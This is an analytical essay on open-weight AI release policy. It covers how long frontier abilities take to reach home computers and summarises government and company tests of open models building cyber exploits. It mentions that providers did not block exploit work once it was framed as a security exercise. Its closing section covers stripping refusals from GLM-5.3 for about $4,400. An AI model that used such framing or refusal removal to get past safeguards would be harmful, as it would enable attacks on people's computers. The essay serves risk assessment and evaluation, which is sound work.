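Defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the private window lasts τ years. The window succeeds if defenders deploy before it closes and before attackers find a substitute. If deployment takes two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need only three months (λ = 4), a one-year window has about an 11% chance of success, and extending it indefinitely would barely raise that. At the model's baseline rates, where defenders take about five months on average and attackers a little over a year, a one-year window has about a 70% chance.

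These rates are assumptions, and other choices reverse the conclusion. If defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers do, releasing the model helps attackers more than defenders. Low-skilled opportunists usually have few substitutes, so a restriction delays them the most, and they gain nearly the full benefit of a public release. They are probably the most important group for a model that runs on an ordinary home computer. When Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, and permanently controlled access in 18.3%. The share for permanently controlled access moved between 7.7% and 32.3% when he narrowed or widened the assumed ranges. The comparison helps identify which quantities to measure, but it can't establish which policy is right.

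For absolute harms, the hardest condition to meet is that a defence exists. More time helps against a pathogen only if defenders have something to put in place, such as screening of DNA orders or a stockpile of masks. Against fabricated images, the only defences may be better laws and faster removal.

Defenders are at a structural disadvantage in deploying AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who also led the paper on marginal risk, are known for arguing that AI spreads through the economy slowly because organisations need time to change how they work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that an attacker, unlike a hospital, does not have to go through that process. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

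Narayanan and Kapoor are still fairly optimistic about cybersecurity, citing the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have outperformed people at finding certain flaws for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders adopted them and had better access to their own systems, so software became safer. This is good evidence that defenders can adapt to a powerful public tool, but weaker evidence that a delay helps, because attackers and defenders could get fuzzers at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

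### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor first made their wider case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They oppose nonproliferation, which for them includes licences for building powerful models and bans on open weights. They argue that much of the knowledge needed to build capable models is already public, that criminals can ignore licences, and that falling costs would force governments to watch more and more people. They also think nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If the defence depends on a few companies keeping their models secure, one leak can defeat it. If many services rely on the same few models, a weakness in one model affects every service that uses it, much as worms once spread through Windows computers worldwide.

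Their alternative is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They argue that early warning systems, funding for research on risks and incentives for defenders to adopt AI would be worth having whatever happens to the technology. They also cautiously support releasing open models, while admitting that this could make a future superintelligent AI harder to control. They would put the main defences downstream of the model, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether it is for marketing or for fraud.

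The later essay puts the gap between frontier and publicly available abilities at a few months at most and concludes that governments should urgently invest in resilience. But a gap that short also gives defenders little time to adapt. In the illustrative calculation, a four-month lag leaves two-thirds of systems exposed. The argument is therefore a stronger case for preparing before a particular ability appears than for relying only on the months between a hosted model and its local equivalent.

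They also explain why governments tend to neglect that preparation. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Events in 2026 gave this some support. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration, fearing cyberattacks, banned worldwide access to Anthropic's hosted model Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading cyber infrastructure.

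Others drew the opposite lesson from Mythos and argued that digital infrastructure would not be ready before an open-weight equivalent arrived. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from the newsletter Interconnects, replies that this argument turns many unknowns into a simple policy that could itself weaken cybersecurity. There are many unknowns, but one of them is whether the infrastructure will be ready, so they do not show that waiting is unnecessary.

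The disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and Toner wants to delay the spread of new abilities a little and use the time to prepare. Özcan and colleagues think there is still a short time to prepare while the threats are comparatively limited, but they want preparation to reinforce governance, not replace it. Most of them could support a temporary delay if someone used it to prepare.

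An open-weight developer can create a short delay of its own. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then broadened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gives the partners a head start, but a school or small hospital outside the group still depends on someone else's patches reaching its machines.

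## How long frontier abilities take to reach a personal computer

The illustrative calculation compared lags of 4 and 12 months, and both are realistic because researchers have measured two different lags. The open-weight lag is the time until any downloadable model matches an earlier frontier model, even if it needs a server to run. The laptop-class lag is the time until a model that runs on one consumer machine does so. It is longer, and it matters more for the argument about home computers.

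### The laptop-class lag

For an estimate published in August 2025, Epoch AI searched public leaderboards for the best open-weight models that would fit on the top gaming card of the time, and fitted a straight line to the best scores over time. It did the same for frontier models. The lag is the average distance in time between the two lines.

| Measure | Average laptop-class lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (composite of many tests) | 6.3 months |
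| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lag estimates overlap because one comes from an index that includes the tests behind the other two. On LM Arena the lag was about a year, but small models were catching up, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

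Individual cases vary a lot around these averages. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in February 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B matched it in under seven months. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 62% in September 2024, and a 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model reached that score in a little over four months.

The estimate predates the models of 2026, but it can be roughly checked with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights. Its ECI score of 144.9 falls between those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, April 2025), so the small model was ten to twelve months behind. The uncertainty range for its score is 141 to 151, which could change the lag by several months in either direction.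 The estimate of 6 to 12 months still looks about right.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* covers a top-end laptop, a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. For each of five dates, its author picked the best open-weight model then available that fitted in memory and wrote at least five tokens a second. The chosen models scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024, 16 in October 2024, 14 in March 2025, 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. The dip to 14 must be a selection error, since the model that scored 16 still fitted on the machine.

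The laptop series shows that local progress comes in jumps, though it does not measure the lag behind the frontier because it includes no frontier model. Scores barely moved for more than a year, then more than doubled when OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. They jumped again in April 2026, when two strong models came out within two days of each other. A single release could therefore leave a defender who plans around an average lag unprepared.

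The post also projects a score of about 75 by May 2027, because scores had doubled every 10.7 months. This projection is doubtful because a model that scores 20 is not twice as capable as one that scores 10 in any clear sense, and Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index.

### How many everyday questions a local model can answer

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of people's ordinary use of AI a local model could handle. They collected over a million single questions: half a million real ChatGPT prompts, half a million reasoning problems, and some 38,500 questions from two difficult exams. They tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion weights per token, a limit that includes gpt-oss-120b, which needs a top-end laptop.

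The researchers checked answers to the exams and reasoning problems against known solutions. For chat prompts, another model compared the local model's answer with one from Qwen3-235B, and a win or tie counted as a success. Qwen3-235B is an open-weight model, so on these prompts the local models only had to match a larger open model, not the best hosted one.

The best single local model succeeded on 23.2% of questions in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. Saad-Falcon and colleagues give a headline figure of 88.7%, but this assumes that someone picks the best of the 20-odd models for every question, already knowing which one got it right, which a home user cannot do. They acknowledge that local models as a group beat hosted ones on some tests because the selection drew on 20 local models and only three hosted ones.

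Local models did much worse on specialised material. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam covering 285 disciplines, gpt-oss-120b got 51.5% right, against 66.5% for the best hosted model. Progress since 2023 was also slower on the hardest reasoning problems than on easier ones. Most misuse that worries governments is closer to specialised work than to the average ChatGPT prompt, so the 71.3% figure probably overstates how well local models would do at it.

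The paper's title refers to accuracy divided by power consumption, which improved 5.3-fold in two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. The improvement matters to a company deciding whether to move work off its servers, but makes little difference to someone planning a crime.

### The open-weight lag

According to the best estimate, from Epoch AI, open-weight models of any size trailed the frontier by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly ahead of it. The average gap grows to six months if the open model's central estimate must be strictly higher than the frontier's. The gap averaged 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

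In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. But according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the coding benchmark WeirdML, it took over a year for an open-weight model, Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4's performance.

These estimates measure the lag from a later date than a defender would. GPT-5 scored 150.0 when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and the Chinese company Moonshot passed that score more than eight months later, in April 2026, when its open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The strict version of the method counts only from when the frontier moved past Kimi's level, around November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. By that count Kimi was about five months behind at release, although defenders could have begun preparing in August.

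The lag can be short even when counted from the first hosted model to reach a given score. Counted this way on the Artificial Analysis index, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was only 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026).

### What it takes to run recent models

Anyone with an ordinary laptop can run a small model. Fedora Magazine's *Run your first local AI model on Fedora with Ollama* describes a test on a ThinkPad with 32 GB of memory and no dedicated graphics card. Qwen3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, took up about 6.5 GB. It produced nonsense on the laptop's built-in graphics chip, so it had to run on the main processor, which is slower than a dedicated graphics card.

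The next steps up are a top gaming card, which costs just under $2,500 without the rest of the computer, and a laptop with 128 GB of memory, which can hold the 63 GB gpt-oss-120b model.

GLM-5.3-Flash is at the edge of the laptop class. Z.AI's *GLM-5.3-Flash* gives the model's size as 320 billion weights, with 18 billion active at a time. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a guide from a company that makes compression tools, lists the memory the model needs at different levels of rounding. The last column shows how often the compressed copy picks the same next token as the original.

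| Bits per weight | Memory needed | Agreement with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 GB | 71–73% |
| 2 | 115 GB | 76–78% |
| 3 | 128–150 GB | 82–86% |
| 4 | 162–210 GB | 88–92% |
| 16 (full) | 650 GB | 100% |

At 4 bits, the usual choice for home use, GLM-5.3-Flash does not fit on any MacBook on sale in May 2026. A 128 GB machine can just fit the smallest 3-bit version, whose output differs from the original's on nearly one token in five. A different token is not always a mistake, because two words may work equally well, but errors can build up over a long piece of code. The published test scores are presumably for the full model.

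Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, is far larger. It has 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active, and runs across two Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB of memory each, according to Digital Trends' *Meta wants you to run its powerful new AI model*. An alternative setup, four Mac Studios with 256 GB each, costs roughly $38,000, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026). A small business or a criminal group could afford that, but few individuals would buy it. Renting a server is more practical for most people who want a model this size.

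Once someone owns the machine, they pay only for electricity, as Edge0 points out in promoting its own local model. If Edge0's memory claim holds up, models larger than gpt-oss-120b would run on much cheaper laptops. The company published the model and its software, so outsiders can check the claim.

### Why the real lag may be longer

Developers of open-weight models may train more heavily towards public benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse than hosted models on private benchmarks, so its four-month figure may be too low. The wider gap on the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index, which relies more on private benchmarks, also suggests an underestimate.

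Short tests also hide differences that matter on long tasks. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, they look similar on single questions, but on a 20-step task where any error causes failure, the first succeeds 82% of the time and the second 36%.

Real results are less tidy, but some fit this pattern. In the scores that Unsloth reproduces, GLM-5.3-Flash nearly ties Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work (84.3 to 85.0), and beats it on some other tests. It trails 56.3 to 69.7 on NL2Repo, which requires building a whole software project from a written description. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise found a longer lag on extended cyberattack exercises than on narrow tasks.

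Long tasks are also harder on home hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a 20,000-token answer cuts the largest model that fits on a 32 GB card from about 40 billion weights to about 25 billion, unless the user also compresses the conversation record. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that recent MacBooks generate text 30 to 50% more slowly after about 10,000 tokens. Letting a small model reason for longer does not always help. In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, the largest of the three Gemma 4 models tested wrote working code for all 10 functions in 51 seconds with its reasoning mode off, but for only 5 of them in 14 minutes with it on.

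Hosted models also come with software that developers may not publish with the weights, such as tools for searching, running code and managing long jobs. Meta used its own program, Muse Code, to direct the work when it demonstrated Muse Spark Open fixing bugs and building an app. Someone who downloads only the weights has to find or build a substitute. This gap may be easier to close than the others, because free agent software for local models already exists, including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Better software would also improve models that people have already downloaded.

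A match on benchmarks may therefore come well before a match in usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it in January 2025. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both from 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. The excitement about R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, so by this standard the practical lag was much longer than four months. The claim that "no one" found R1 valuable is surely an exaggeration.

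Some choices in the estimates make the lag look longer. For example, Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in a graphics card's memory, which excludes people who accept slower output or heavier compression. It expects that including them would modestly shorten the laptop-class lag. Six to 12 months seems a fair estimate for short questions but is probably too short for difficult work with many steps.

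### Do the worst abilities stay at the frontier?

The premise that the worst abilities stay at the frontier could mean that the most capable models at any given time are hosted ones, which the measurements support. It could also mean that a particular dangerous ability will stay on providers' servers, but the same measurements count against that. If the lag is constant, an ability reaches home computers a fixed time after it first appears, however far the frontier has moved by then.

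OpenAI's o1 is a good example for the laptop class. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in December 2024, when only OpenAI's customers could use it. By the end of July 2025, less than eight months later, Alibaba had released a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion weights that scored 53 and ran on one gaming card. The newest abilities were still out of reach for home users, since xAI's hosted Grok 4 scored 68 that month.

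Counting models of any size, Kimi K2.6 brought open-weight AI to GPT-5's level. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2 to Kimi's 151.6. The frontier was comfortably ahead again, but anyone with a suitable server could still download a model at GPT-5's level. Absolute harms depend on when models with a given ability become available to download, and a stronger hosted model does not delay that.

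In late 2026 the frontier was still well ahead. Anthropic's hosted Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in yaroslavvb's June data, against 51 for GLM-5.2, and OpenAI later limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers. But open models were nearing the level where hosted ones had made a large jump. AISI saw some of the biggest advances in cyber ability since it began testing in two hosted models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By October, the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind in that field, according to Epoch AI. If laptop-class models trail by their general lag of 6 to 12 months, the April abilities would reach home computers between October 2026 and April 2027. This is a rough projection, because that lag comes from tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the long tasks where Mythos stood out may take longer.

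The lag could also lengthen if a company grew worried about misuse and stopped publishing laptop-class models. Abilities that rely on knowing many obscure facts may never fit well into a small file, while those that depend mainly on reasoning face fewer obstacles.

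## Tests of what open models can do in cyberattacks

Since July 2026, government institutes in Britain and the United States, several testing companies, Epoch AI and Anthropic have tested how well open-weight models can attack computers. The tests used practice networks or copies of real software. Nearly all the open-weight models tested need a server, so the results show more about how far such models lag behind the frontier than about what a laptop can do.

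### Short tasks and simulated networks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, tested models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking encryption. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and eight suited an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest hosted models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

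AISI also built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open-weight models it tested internally from January to September 2025.

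That range is for GLM-5.2, currently the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not Anthropic's best model. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and treats the network comparison as weaker evidence.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. If planning was the problem, better software for managing long tasks might help the same model get further.

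A stronger open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, followed within weeks. AISI tested it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two best hosted models did so in six and seven out of ten.

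The simulated network is easier to attack than a real company's in some important ways. Nobody monitors it, it has no defensive software, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route through it. On a monitored network, an attacker whose model succeeds one time in ten would fail nine times on average before succeeding, and the victim could notice any of those failures. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended networks, and to cases where someone directs the model and gives it initial access.

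Irregular ran simulated attacks with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so GLM-5.3 may have been about eight months behind on long attacks. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* adds that leading hosted models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests. Those scenarios may have differed in difficulty, but that would not easily explain such a wide gap.

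The other company, Vals AI, found a narrower gap in a study that Wired reported in November. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, models had to break into a company's network through its public website in one scenario, and get into one company's network to reach another's in a harder one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved partners can use, met about 81% of the objectives overall, and a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. If the overall figures are plain averages of the two scenarios, DeepSeek's model met about 78% of the objectives in the easier one and OpenAI's met about 75%.

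The DeepSeek model also cost $2 to $3 per attempt, compared with $17 to $46. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, says in The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* that the price gives security staff a strong reason to use open models too, and that limits on hosted models may work less well than their developers expected.

By the end of the year AISI had a harder network, Zero Energy, with better defences and no planted route. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* on December 2 that two OpenAI models had compromised it without human help. The planted route was a fair objection to the earlier results, but it no longer supports the claim that AI cannot attack a hardened network. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them could compromise Zero Energy between April and July 2027. These dates are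 only a guess, because AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that hosted ones had made in April.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

An attacker builds an exploit on their own copy of the software, where nobody sees the failed attempts, and can keep trying for as long as they can pay for the computing power. The lack of active defenders therefore matters much less in tests of exploit-building than in tests on simulated networks.

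Several testers used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, the tester gives the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. The model earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from crashing V8 to running code of the attacker's choice. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines ExploitBench with CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles from a university training site.

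| Model | ExploitBench milestones reached | CTF-Archive puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI's short tasks gave the same lag. To reach this figure, CAISI used a method from exam scoring called item response theory, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

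p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The method lets researchers compare models that took different tests, but it reduces hacking skill to a single number, θ. A model that is good at building exploits and poor at long intrusions can get the same θ as one with the opposite strengths.

CAISI tested the hosted models with their providers' outer safeguards switched off to measure their maximum ability. Ordinary customers of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 get a more restricted product. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards. The scores therefore show how far open-weight models trail in ability, but probably overstate the advantage an attacker would gain by using a hosted model.

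In July, UK AISI and CAISI ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3, which scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious milestone, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable hosted models reached it on an average of 20. At that point, a supporter of the low-risk argument could reasonably say that open-weight models helped with parts of an exploit but couldn't finish one.

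GLM-5.3 changed this in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post dated September 29, that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done in April. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, by Anthropic's figures, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference of six attempts. On a harder private benchmark, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 gained full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* puts Mythos at 6% on this test and two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1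 Flash, at zero. These success counts are too small to show whether GLM-5.3 or Mythos is better.

An attacker can run the model repeatedly, so the chance of exploiting a given flaw may be higher than the 12% success rate per attempt. If Anthropic made ten attempts on each of the 41 flaws, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the model would exploit a given flaw at least once in ten attempts about 73% of the time (1 − 0.878¹⁰). But the flaws are surely not equally hard. The same 50 successes could come from five flaws that the model exploits every time and 36 that it never does. Repeating an attempt would then add nothing, and the attacker would do best to try the model on many flaws and use the exploits that work.

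Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding. It sells hosted models that compete with free ones, is considering going public, and wants governments to regulate AI. But CAISI, which sells no models, had already on September 17 called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Z.ai, which has its own reason to promote the model, also says it is strong. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai trained the model specifically on cyber tasks in controlled environments, so its scores may overstate its broader skill.

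Memorisation can inflate these scores too. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model drew on code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs, Help Net Security reports. A model that remembers the original program can notice what someone changed, but that does not help it find a flaw that was there all along. In some runs the memory only confirmed what the model had already found, so the 80% figure overstates how many successes depended on memorisation.

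This objection applies less to Anthropic's work on unknown flaws. In one session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several new flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in software for network devices. Because they were experts who chose the targets, these sessions are better evidence of what GLM-5.3 adds to a skilled team than of what it gives a beginner.

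### Why a published fix can help attackers

Epoch AI's experiment came closest to a real attack on ordinary people. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read Mozilla's security fixes before they reach users. This patch gap has long existed, but turning a fix into an exploit used to take so much time and expertise that few attackers could do it before the update arrived.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each of the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, they gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public on the release date and up to 48 hours to work. It succeeded against all six, and the fastest success took 12 hours. Each exploit was a web page that read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, without a click or a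 download. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords or the files that keep people logged in to websites. The team worked in an offline copy, so no Firefox users were at risk.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Ament and colleagues had first spent more than $100,000 on building the test environment and on preliminary runs. If an attacker had to pay all of that, attacking six versions of the browser would cost him more than $16,000 per version, which would deter a bored teenager but not an established criminal group. He might not need to spend that much, because some of the money went toward making the experiment realistic and safe. He could also spread the initial cost over more versions by attacking new ones as they came out.

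The six successes are less independent than they look, because all the attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox used the same unpublished flaw. Firefox has several layers of protection, and a flaw revealed by a fix was not enough on its own to get through them. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of October 27, so the next attacker would have to find a replacement. But the experiment also suggests that GLM-5.3 can do more than read a fix. It diagnosed crashes, gave up on approaches that failed and joined several stages together.

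Similar attacks on Chrome failed, even though the team spent around $100,000 on them too. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot planned to release in early November. The evidence that it might be better at this work came from Moonshot's own early benchmarks.

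The result matters for the adaptation window because even weekly updates can leave attackers time to use an exploit. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. Suppose a fix becomes public just after one update and reaches users in the next. If building an exploit takes two days, an attacker has about five days to use it, even against people who install every update immediately. People who put off updates are exposed for longer. If the fix becomes public the day before an update, people who install that update immediately are protected before the exploit is ready.

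When defenders use a hosted frontier model to find flaws before attackers, they have to publish fixes, and in an open-source project each fix is a clue for someone with a weaker model. The head start that the low-risk argument relies on can therefore give attackers targets. It still helps users overall if the fixes reach them quickly, because a fix permanently removes a flaw that anyone could otherwise discover, but it helps much less if the fixes are public for weeks before reaching users.

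Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to release, moving them more quickly from test versions to the main release, and not releasing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping code private offers some protection, but Anthropic has shown that Mythos can recover this kind of information from compiled Windows programs. Ament and colleagues did not test whether open-weight models could do the same and make no claim about whether such models help attackers more than defenders overall.

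### One stage of an attack, and a short lag

A skeptic can accept these results and still doubt that they amount to much harm, because an exploit is only one stage of a crime. A thief also has to get people to open the malicious page, avoid being noticed and turn what he steals into money. The testers also did some of the work in advance. AISI gave the models access to the network, ExploitBench handed them the flaw, and Epoch AI paid for a long period of preparation. Epoch AI's attempts to exploit Chrome, the best-defended real product in these tests, failed. In Semgrep's own test, GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Code at spotting a common type of flaw, but the company's chief technology officer, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that open-weight models had not yet caught up with Mythos's most consequential abilities. He said this before GLM-5.3 came out.

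Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts some skeptics' argument that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, since GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If that is correct, matching Mythos is less of a milestone. It would also support the premise that people can misuse hosted models anyway, because GPT-5.5 was on general sale while Anthropic kept Mythos for selected defenders. But attackers would still have to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. In Epoch AI's experiment, by contrast, no provider of GLM-5.3 refused or blocked the work once the team had described it as a security exercise.

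Critics of the low-risk argument can point out that these limits didn't last long. In July, Kimi K3 completed no exploits on ExploitBench, and by late September Anthropic had counted 50 from GLM-5.3. The setups differed, which may partly explain the jump, but GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 also differed on Anthropic's private benchmark, where the same team tested both. The preparation time that AISI measured is only months, and it shortened between 2025 and 2026. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had been on the skeptical side of the debate about Mythos, but by October 30 he was reconsidering his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*.

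The argument that an exploit is only one stage of an attack is weaker for organised criminals, who already know how to send links to thousands of people and sell stolen passwords. If a group lacked only the technical stage, a model that supplies it could make the whole attack possible. A beginner who lacks every stage gains less. The skeptics' point about harm is stronger, because all of these experiments measured ability in settings that the testers had prepared. None measured how many attackers would use the models, how many victims they would reach or how much they would steal, which only evidence from real attacks can show.

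### How close this is to a home computer

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights (Sivesind 2026, *Alert*). At 4 bits per weight it would take up about 400 GB, more than three times as much memory as any laptop has. CAISI ran an 8-bit version on data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware objects to Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 on the grounds that the model needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a useful speed. Epoch AI bought its computing from companies that host the model. A laptop owner could do the same, but would then depend on a provider.

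The result most relevant to home computers comes from GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller model at the edge of the laptop class. Anthropic gave it public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. Kumari reports that it combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's failure on Chrome, because Anthropic's researchers told the model which flaws to use. Since both flaws were already known, the danger is to people who have not updated their software.

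Anthropic based its cost for that test on a hosted service. The 3-bit copy that fits on a 128 GB laptop might make enough errors to ruin an eight-hour job, but a desktop with 256 GB of memory can hold the 4-bit version, which is closer to the original model. Someone with such a desktop may already be able to exploit known flaws on computers whose owners are slow to update, though none of these tests measured how well the compressed copies do this.

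## Removing refusals from open models compared with jailbreaking hosted ones

The premise that people can misuse hosted models anyway is partly right. Some hosted models are very easy to jailbreak, but others have resisted jailbreaks well in tests, and removing an open-weight model's refusals is usually easier than jailbreaking a hosted one.

### What refusal removal costs

Anthropic altered a copy of GLM-5.3 to see how far it could weaken the model's refusals. According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, this took about 2,200 GPU hours, worth about $4,400. The altered model refused 2% and 3% of requests in two standard sets of harmful questions, and 12% in another. It scored the same as the original on tests of scientific ability and lost only a few percent on some of the cyber tests. Kumari also reports that it could still do most of its normal tasks.

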